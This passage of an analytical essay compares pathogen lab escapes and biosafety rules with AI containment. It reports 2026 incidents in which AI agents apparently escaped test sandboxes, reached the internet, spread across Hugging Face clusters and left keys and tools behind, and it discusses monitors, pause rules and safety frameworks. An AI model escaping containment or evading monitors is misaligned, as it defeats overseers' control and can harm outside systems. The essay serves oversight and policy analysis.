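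Quarantine did much to limit the spread, but luck probably helped. At the values of R and k used earlier for SARS, about 62 per cent of cases infect nobody, so even without quarantine there would be about a one in four chance that at least five of six cases infected nobody. If all cases had been about equally infectious, with the same average of three infections each, that outcome would have been almost impossible.

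In the summer of 2019, an animal vaccine factory in Lanzhou used expired disinfectant, and its waste gas carried live *Brucella* bacteria to a veterinary institute and the surrounding neighbourhoods. By the end of November 2020, 10,528 of the 68,571 people tested were positive. Dhawan and colleagues call this the largest laboratory-origin outbreak on record, which is hard to reconcile with the 1977 pandemic and with another of their own cases, a 1995 epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis that infected at least 100,000 people and killed about 300. Many investigators traced that epidemic to a virus strain used in a local laboratory, but some of them began to doubt this after the strain turned up again between 2000 and 2003, far from any laboratory that used it.

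Even a very contagious pathogen can be stopped if people are willing to remove its hosts. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a damaged drain at Pirbright in England, which housed a research institute and a vaccine plant. The outbreak, for which Dhawan and colleagues give a reproduction number (R) of about 15, reached eight premises. The authorities ended it by culling 1,578 animals and restricting the movement of livestock. Culling isn't an option when the hosts are people, but defenders can remove computers that are hosting an escaped AI agent.

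### What the counts leave out

Famous cases are weak evidence of how often pathogens escape. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infections among people working or studying in laboratories, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes. The figures come from a search of medical journals, biosafety databases and online reports in English, Chinese and German. Procedural errors caused 69 per cent of the infections. SARS, anthrax and polio accounted for three escapes each.

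These figures mostly reflect which accidents people write about. The United States had 238 of the 309 infections, surely more because of better reporting than worse laboratories. Half of the infections involved one type of *Salmonella*, and 109 of those came from a single outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories. Blacksell and colleagues acknowledge that relying on public information biased their results. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a newer review with some of the same authors, covers three more years and found 712 infections, more than twice as many, and accidents are unlikely to have suddenly become that common.

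*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) covers only pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. The researchers started with existing lists, press reports and government documents and followed up the sources, without a fixed search procedure. They found 71 events, including deliberate attacks and many exposures in which nobody fell ill. An earlier review of medical papers had found only three such events. The researchers call their total a "generously underestimated lower bound" for the United States and think the undercount may be even greater elsewhere.

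Laboratory accidents can go unreported because the worker may be blamed, the laboratory may lose its funding, or a government may want to keep a weapons programme secret. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. Deaths are harder to hide than mild infections, so the published cases probably understate the number of infections and overstate how often they are fatal.

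Compulsory reporting gives a better idea of what usually happens. US laboratories handling the most dangerous pathogens and toxins filed 639 release reports between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven of them involved infections, and none of the infected people died or infected anyone else. The AI record has no equivalent reports, only what a few companies and one government institute chose to disclose, and Anthropic missed one of its own incidents for about seven months.

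### Where COVID-19 came from

WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, a panel of 27 experts, published its latest report in June 2025. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) considers four explanations:

- **Spread from animals.** The virus passed to people from bats, or from another animal that had caught it. Most of the published scientific evidence supports this. Many early cases had links to the Huanan market in Wuhan, and samples from the market contained genetic traces of wild animals that could have carried the virus. But nobody has found an infected animal there, and the closest known bat viruses are too different to be the direct source.
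- **A research accident.** A scientist became infected while collecting samples or working in a laboratory. Wuhan has laboratories that studied related coronaviruses, and some early patients had no known link to the market. The group could neither confirm this explanation nor rule it out, because China had not supplied staff health records or details of the laboratories' work and safety.
- **Imported frozen food.** The group had found no new evidence for this since its 2022 report.
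- **Deliberate alteration followed by an accident.** The group found no scientific evidence that favoured this over natural evolution, which can produce the same features.

The group didn't see the raw data from any source. Three members, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth resigned. When the report came out, WHO's director-general said China had not handed over hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, and that other governments had not shared their intelligence reports. "All hypotheses must remain on the table," he said, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

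US intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. By early 2025 the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA favoured a laboratory origin, the last two with low confidence, while several other agencies had leaned towards natural spread, also with low confidence. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) goes further and presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Anthony Fauci, the former chief medical adviser, of promoting a "preferred narrative" of natural origin. According to Carlson's *Animal spillover?* (2026), the release of Fauci's pandemic diaries that month had revived the argument. But a dispute about what officials in Washington said doesn't make up for the missing records from Wuhan. The question is open, though a natural origin is still the better-supported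 explanation in the scientific literature.

Dhawan and colleagues listed features that recur in seven outbreaks commonly attributed to laboratories or vaccine makers, such as an unusual strain or a delayed official response. They found several of these features in the early history of COVID-19, but stress that this doesn't establish where the virus came from. The list also can't show how often natural outbreaks have the same features, and governments can be slow and secretive about those too.

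WHO estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic killed 20 million people or more, so its origin greatly affects the record of pathogen releases. If a research accident caused the pandemic, that one release was a global catastrophe and killed far more people than all other known releases combined. If the virus instead came from animals, no known laboratory accident has come close to that toll.

Uncertainty about the origin alone has a large effect on any average. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a research accident should add four million expected deaths to the record, several times the usual estimate for 1977. Even at 5 per cent, the addition is a million. It is therefore misleading to say either that laboratory accidents have proved catastrophic or that history shows they are nearly harmless. Both origins are compatible with a virus killing more than ten million people after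 very few introductions, and the dispute is about whether one of those introductions came from a laboratory.

### Deliberate attacks

Deliberate biological attacks since the 1970s have killed far fewer people than their perpetrators probably hoped. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious cult with some trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway had an initial toll of 13 deaths, but that attack used sarin, a nerve gas that can't multiply.

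In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. Manheim and Lewis point out that the attacker got both the samples and the training from defensive research. Containment does little to stop a release by someone who is authorized to work inside the laboratory.

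Manheim and Lewis also list an anthrax epidemic in Rhodesia in the late 1970s as a deliberate attack, though other researchers think it may have been natural. It infected thousands of people and killed at least 82. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with *Salmonella*, which made 751 people ill and killed nobody.

Few groups have tried such attacks, so their failures are weak evidence that the next group would fail. None of the attacks used a pathogen able to start a pandemic, so they provide almost no evidence about what a deliberate release of one would do. They do suggest that money, scientific training and a wish to kill are often not enough to succeed, which is relevant to an escaped agent that would have to find people to do its laboratory work.

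### Expected deaths from a year in the laboratory

Small outbreaks are a poor guide to the average if a rare one could kill a billion people. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. In support of the pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated how many deaths such work on influenza should be expected to cause. They multiplied four quantities:

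- **An accidental infection.** US reports showed four infections in high-containment laboratories over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year.
- **Uncontrolled spread from that infection.** Models gave a chance of 5 to 60 per cent.
- **The share of the world that catches it.** Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent.
- **The share of infected people who die.** They used 1 to 60 per cent, the top figure being close to the recorded death rate for people with H5N1 bird flu.

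The first two give a chance of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year of starting a pandemic. With a world population of seven billion, the product of all four is 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. (The paper puts the smallest pandemic at two million deaths, but its inputs give about 17 million. That seems to be a slip, since the figure of 2,000 only works with the larger number.)

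Expected deaths are an average over many hypothetical laboratory-years. At least 99.9 per cent of those years would have no pandemic, but a pandemic in one of the remaining years could be enormous. A laboratory could therefore operate for decades without an accident even if this estimate is correct.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also used data from a US research institute that had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per 100 full-time worker-years. This raised their estimate of the chance of a pandemic to between 0.05 and 0.6 per cent per worker-year.

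The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets at his laboratory in Rotterdam, replied in 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He calculated that his laboratory, with ten authorised workers, would cause an infection that spread to other people far less often than once every 33 billion years, about seven times the age of the Earth.

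His figure per worker is about two billion times lower than the one based on the institute's data. The gap comes from seven changes, and Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) answered each of them in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
|---|---|---|
| He used national reports, which listed no virus infections among 70,000 worker-years | 700 | The reports count everyone with permission to enter, however little they work there, and many infections go unreported |
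| His laboratory has better equipment, training and procedures | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Staff are vaccinated against H5N1 | 3 | Accident rates already include many vaccinated workers, and a vaccine may not match a new strain |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Somebody has to notice the exposure |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more realistic |
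| Exposed staff go into quarantine | 100 | This also has no data behind it, and it fails if nobody notices |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 | Researchers chose ferrets because they were supposed to predict spread in people |

Three of the changes (the accident data, the reduced shedding and the quarantine) together account for a factor of seven million. Fouchier also thought the assumed death rates were unrealistic, but his figure of 33 billion years doesn't depend on that argument.

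Multiplying the numbers matters more than the numbers themselves, because safeguards can fail together. Most of Fouchier's safeguards protect only people in his own laboratory who know they may have been exposed. In 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent dangerous material out of containment three times because they wrongly thought it was safe. A mistake like that bypasses the cabinets, the vaccination and the quarantine at once.

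If the virus had a one-in-a-million chance each year of leaving the laboratory without anyone noticing, and a 5 per cent chance of then spreading, it would cause a pandemic about once in 20 million years. That is more than 1,600 times as often as Fouchier calculated, so this kind of escape would account for almost all of the risk. Nobody can rule out a one-in-a-million mistake by listing the precautions against other mistakes. Fouchier's figure of once in 33 billion years therefore isn't credible as an estimate of the total risk, although he is probably right that his laboratory was safer than average.

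Lipsitch and Inglesby's range has weaknesses too, and they listed several themselves. None of the four infections in their main data involved a virus, a strain that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people, and the upper death rate assumes that H5N1 would stay as deadly after adapting to a new host.

A later estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific was much closer to theirs than to Fouchier's. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports it as a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance per year that an accident in US research of this kind would start a pandemic. The paper multiplies this by eight to include deliberate misuse and research in other countries, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 per cent per year.

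The total risk depends on the number of laboratories, just as it depended on the number of runs for AI agents. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses altered to spread between mammals as of 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, their combined chance of causing a pandemic would be 0.14 to 1.4 per cent a year. Natural influenza pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years, or roughly 3 per cent a year, so they would be more frequent even at the upper figure.

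The two sides had accident data to argue about. A similar calculation for an escaped agent would have no measured rate of full escape to start from. Its later steps also have no past cases from which to estimate a range, unlike the spread of influenza.

### Mirror bacteria

Some biologists also argue that a single release could cause a global catastrophe. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which don't exist and which some of them had once hoped to make. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each, and a mirror bacterium would use the other.

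The body's defences recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules and break them down with enzymes that fit those shapes. Adamala and colleagues argued that a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of the usual molecules, might get past many of these defences and multiply in people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It could persist in soil and water and spread as an invasive species. Adamala and colleagues couldn't rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Drugs might save some patients, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems with them.

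This argument needs fewer premises than the one about an escaped agent. The bacterium would do harm simply by growing, without aims or a plan, and would live on nutrients that are already everywhere. If people could catch it from their surroundings, it also wouldn't need to pass from person to person, so the low R that limited anthrax at Sverdlovsk would be much less reassuring.

The weakest point in the argument is the claim that a mirror bacterium could thrive outside a laboratory. Much of the food around it would be in the wrong form, and it might grow too slowly to compete with ordinary bacteria or to overwhelm a healthy person. Some immune defences also don't depend on molecular handedness. Adamala and colleagues addressed these objections in a technical report and concluded that some mirror bacteria could find enough usable nutrients, but their evidence comes from separate molecules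 and ordinary microbes. They say nobody should do the experiment that would settle the question, and a realistic test of AI self-replication on the open internet presents the same problem.

They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take a large, deliberate effort. They recommended stopping before anyone builds one, unless new evidence shows it would be safe. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee also recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror life.

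Later disagreement has mostly been about how much research to restrict. Ting Zhu, a chemist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image proteins, has argued that mirror cells are still very far off and that broad limits could hold back useful work. Mirror molecules can't reproduce, and they could make good drugs because they break down slowly in the body. Adamala and colleagues also wanted research on these molecules to continue. The difficult cases fall between mirror molecules and mirror cells. For example, a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins would help chemists make drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a living mirror cell.

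## Containment in biology and in AI

The debate about mirror life is mostly about which experiments should happen at all. For dangerous work that does go ahead, biologists rely on containment, and AI developers have borrowed parts of their system since 2023. Biological containment is backed by legal duties and government inspectors that have few equivalents in AI, but biologists designed it for organisms that can't look for a way out.

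### The four biosafety levels

US laboratories follow a manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It defines four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, each adding precautions to the one below.

| Level | Typical organisms | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood ones that rarely make healthy adults ill | Trained and supervised staff, who can work on open benches |
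| BSL-2 | Ones of moderate risk, which infect people mainly through the mouth, eyes or broken skin | Limited access, and enclosed cabinets for work that could cause splashes or airborne droplets |
| BSL-3 | Ones that can cause serious or fatal disease when people breathe them in | Cabinets for all work with the organism, two sets of self-closing doors, and air that flows inwards |
| BSL-4 | Exotic ones that cause life-threatening disease, usually with no treatment | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, a shower on the way out, and a separate building or isolated zone |

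According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, a biosafety level is the result of a risk assessment, so the same organism may need different levels depending on the experiment and the amount involved. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, US laboratories could test patients' swabs at BSL-2 but had to grow the virus at BSL-3. Michigan Tech's *Biosafety Levels for Management of Biological Organisms* makes the laboratory's director responsible for the assessment, with help from the institution's biosafety committee. According to CSUSB's *Summary of Recommended Biosafety Levels for Infectious Agents*, a close relative of a BSL-4 organism stays at BSL-4 until there is enough data to move it.

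Who inspects a laboratory depends on what it keeps. The strictest rules cover the pathogens and toxins on a federal list of "select agents". CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* puts their number at 63. An organisation must register to keep any of them, the FBI checks its staff, and federal inspectors can arrive unannounced. If a select agent gets past the main barriers, the organisation must tell the government immediately and send a written report within seven days, even if nobody falls ill.

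The government can then suspend the work or impose a fine. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis in a laboratory, and the university didn't report it for more than a year. The CDC stopped all the university's research on select agents, and the university later paid $1 million to settle the case.

Much other work gets less scrutiny. Laboratories with federal grants answer mainly to their own committees and their funders, and a private laboratory that works with unlisted organisms may have no federal biosafety inspector. In December 2022, a city code officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse. The building housed an unlicensed laboratory with about a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens.

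### US rules on making pathogens more dangerous

Biosafety levels govern how a laboratory does an experiment. A separate policy governs whether the US government will fund "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Some of this research is harmless, but it also includes the bird flu experiments that Lipsitch and Inglesby debated with Fouchier.

A 2024 policy on gain-of-function research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that research institutions had already prepared to follow it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous research of this kind. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research*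 (2025) promised a replacement policy within 120 days, with better enforcement and reporting.

That deadline passed in early September 2025 without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers experiments that could seriously harm society and that seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an organism spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, or recreating one that no longer exists. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the list.

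Projects that might come close to the limit can get funding only after an independent body has reviewed them. The researchers must submit a plan to change the experiment so that the dangerous outcome doesn't arise, and a promise to do dangerous work carefully won't qualify. If an experiment turns out to be dangerous anyway, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

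The definition leaves out experiments in which experts would consider a dangerous outcome possible but highly unlikely. This is practical, since almost any experiment could produce a surprise. But across many thousands of experiments, some unlikely outcomes will occur, so a lot depends on whether researchers recognise them and obey the 24-hour rule. Each year, the review body can also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work isn't covered.

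The policy's largest gap is research at institutions that take no federal funding. It sets conditions only on that funding, so these institutions are "strongly encouraged", but not required, to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require new legislation.

Another gap is that research done entirely on computers is still allowed, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country or organisation on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy calls for officials to watch how AI is used in biology but doesn't ban its use in hazardous projects.

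Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, takes neither side of the dispute and identifies the policy's main change as the move from a list of pathogens to a judgement about consequences. The select-agent rules still use a list, which is easier to enforce but can't include an organism that nobody has made yet. Much of the new system doesn't exist yet, because institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The suspension from 2025 stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the reviews can begin.

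### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "modeled loosely" on biosafety levels, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously couldn't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the leading models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate by themselves, which Anthropic defined as an overall success rate of 50 per cent on a set of test tasks.

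The policy separated the risks of letting people use a model from "containment risks", which arise from merely having one. Someone might steal the model, or it might escape during internal use. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the company to contain.

Anthropic also pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Biologists wrote the BSL-4 rules with existing pathogens in mind, whereas the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. The company therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

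In October 2024 Anthropic changed "ASL" to mean a set of safeguards rather than a kind of model, which brought it closer to how biologists use biosafety levels. At the same time, the company made replication a "checkpoint" that no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically. In May 2025 it applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, as a precaution against chemical and biological misuse.

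In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests had been much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models came out before the results did. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and it thought one company might not be able to put the strictest safeguards in place by itself.

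Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, keeps the term "ASL" only for safeguards that already exist. For more capable models, it asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low, rather than a specific list of controls. It also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, or if it falls behind competitors that all have strong safeguards. It says it may also pause in other circumstances, but doesn't promise to.

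In *Rogue AI is already here* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger accuses Anthropic of betrayal for abandoning its commitment because others were racing ahead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is on balance better than keeping commitments that the company wouldn't follow. GovAI is probably right that such a promise would be worth little. But people living near a BSL-4 laboratory would not be reassured to learn that its precautions depended on what rival laboratories were doing.

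### Do the current frameworks still name replication or loss of control?

GovAI counts 11 other companies with frameworks like Anthropic's. They mostly dropped replication as a separate trigger, while loss of control became more prominent, largely because of regulation.

Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that automates research, and one concerns misaligned systems that people rely on heavily. The last comes closest to addressing loss of control. It covers systems that could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely through sabotage, and Anthropic expects it to apply first inside AI companies.

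OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts autonomous replication in a "research" category, for risks that don't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, does include loss of control. A model in the highest of the framework's three tiers of ability could gain resources and expand its capacity while people were trying to stop it. That comes close to describing a replicating agent, though OpenAI calls most of the tiers exploratory.

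Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run extra copies of themselves on rented hardware. DeepMind dropped this threshold in a 2025 revision. The September 2025 version instead covers misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control. It also lists self-replication among the capabilities that could contribute to a risk.

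| Framework | Is replication a named risk? | Is loss of control a named risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No | In part, as sabotage by misaligned systems |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Only as a research category | In part, through self-improvement |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | No, but the highest tier comes close | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No | In substance, as misalignment |
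| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Only as a contributing capability | Yes |

This arrangement is reasonable if a dangerous agent will always be highly capable in other ways, but the replication tests of 2026 cast doubt on that assumption.

### Comparing the two regimes

| | US laboratories with dangerous pathogens | Leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding for listed pathogens, and a condition of funding for much other work | Mostly voluntary, with some binding duties in California and the EU |
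| Independent inspection | Federal inspectors, for listed pathogens | No routine inspection of containment, and reviewers are usually ones the company chose |
| Incident reporting | Immediate for a listed pathogen, even if nobody is hurt | Within days or weeks, and often only if there is serious harm |
| Number of sites | About 50 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide in 2023, and far more at BSL-3 | About a dozen companies with published frameworks, using many data centres |
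| Can the contained thing search for a way out? | No | Yes |

Krueger overstated the case in March 2026 by writing that AI developers, unlike operators of critical infrastructure, don't have to report incidents or let outsiders investigate. Since January 2026, a Californian law has required the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code agree to report serious security breaches within five days, including cases where a model copies out its own weights. The law behind the code is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break it.

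But the Californian law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers some models that deceive their developer, but developers might not have to report a full escape that hurt nobody. A registered laboratory would have to report a pathogen's escape immediately, even if it infected no one. The biological rule is better for learning about rare disasters, because near misses are much more common.

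Independent inspection differs even more between the two fields. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the public version covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or if a trust that oversees the company requests one. The company selects the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval, and describes the reviews as an experiment. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, computer scientist James Mickens commends OpenAI and Anthropic for disclosing the July incidents but says outsiders can't fully verify their accounts. The public also can't know whether similar incidents had happened many times before.

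The last row of the table matters most for designing barriers. Suppose a containment system has 10,000 potential exits, and one is open by mistake. An accident that hits one exit at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the open one. An agent that tries 1,000 of them has a 1 in 10 chance of finding it, and ten agents that split all 10,000 between them are certain to find it. A low accident rate is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox will hold a capable agent.

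An air filter that stops this year's viruses will very probably stop next year's, because viruses don't get smaller or learn to get past it, but a sandbox that held one AI model may not hold its successor. AISI came close to admitting this after its own incident, when it said it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. BSL-4 labs take the opposite approach by default with poorly understood organisms, starting with strict containment and relaxing it as evidence comes in.

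### Pathogen laboratories or test flights?

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, compares AI companies with pathogen laboratories. A carmaker can test a faulty prototype on its own grounds without endangering anyone outside, but a pathogen may leak from a laboratory if nobody monitors conditions such as air pressure. The essay argues that AI companies are more like the laboratory, especially when they let a model write the security code that is supposed to contain it. It asks companies, at a minimum, to log and analyse all internal use of their best models, and eventually to use controls that can interrupt a model while it is working.

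One reader replied that aircraft would be a better comparison. Engineers can test the parts of an aircraft indoors, but eventually somebody has to fly the whole aircraft, which can then damage its surroundings. The author answered that the point was partly that an internal test could breach containment irreparably.

Both comparisons seem useful, but for different stages. The aircraft comparison describes testing better, because tests without internet access can't show everything that an agent meant to use the internet will do. The pathogen comparison better describes what might follow if a copy survived, because an agent, like a pathogen but unlike an aircraft, could replicate. Aviation also has a tradition of independent investigators who publish the causes of accidents, which pathogen laboratories mostly lack.

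OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that teaches models by reward. Ideally these would be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company admits that matching the rigour of those fields will be hard, because each new level of AI ability brings new and complicated behaviour.

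### What evaluators and companies changed after the incidents

AISI said it would stop giving agents internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Staff will have to justify access each time, and finer controls will limit what an agent can reach. AISI is also adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It is searching its older tests for similar behaviour and planned an independent review by METR.

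According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in mid-August. The company also strengthened its sandboxes, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and redesigned its network so that no single failure would let an agent reach the internet. This network design resembles the overlapping barriers of a BSL-4 laboratory.

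OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all tests and reward-based training in which its stronger models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored work uses.

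The rule about pausing may be the most important of these changes. In June, on-call staff saw an alert and advised that the test could continue, but under the new rule uncertainty is a reason to stop. An hour would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to spread across Hugging Face's clusters, but only if the detectors had picked them up near the start.

The safeguards became stricter again in the autumn. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity abilities, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage from research to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that models are now trained without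 an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

A fast off switch would have solved only part of the problem in July. OpenAI took days to find every version of the model, and the agents had left keys and tools behind.

### Models that nobody can recall

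Containment measures do not apply to an open-weight model once its developer has released it, because the release is deliberate and permanent. Containment can only delay when a given level of ability becomes available to everyone.

That delay is short. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity.

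If that gap holds, open-weight models will match the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model used in the July attack, by around the start of 2027. This estimate is rough because benchmark scores may not capture the persistence and coordination that the attack required. Most of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI never released, and open-weight models are further behind unreleased models than public ones.

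Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, and some makers of biological AI models have excluded data on viruses. But other people can train the released model further on virus data that is still online, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains. The article quotes a researcher, Pannu, who would give legitimate scientists access to such data but not post it where nobody can track who downloads it, which is roughly how the select-agent system treats pathogens.

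Publishing a pathogen's genome is similar in some ways to releasing a model's weights. Scientists published the complete genome of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and nobody can withdraw it. But a genome only describes the virus, so someone who wanted to make it would still need a laboratory, materials that suppliers may refuse to sell, and skills that take years to learn. Someone with a model's weights and suitable computers can have the model running the same day.

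With a pathogen, most of the difficult work comes before the release, but with an open-weight model it comes after somebody has a working copy.

Publication can also help defenders. Vaccine makers began work on COVID-19 vaccines from the virus's published genome, and researchers used open-weight models to test self-replication. Defenders can also use stronger closed models to find and fix flaws in the months before open-weight models catch up. Whether they will use that time well is uncertain, since many system owners had roughly as long to install the patch against Slammer and didn't do so.
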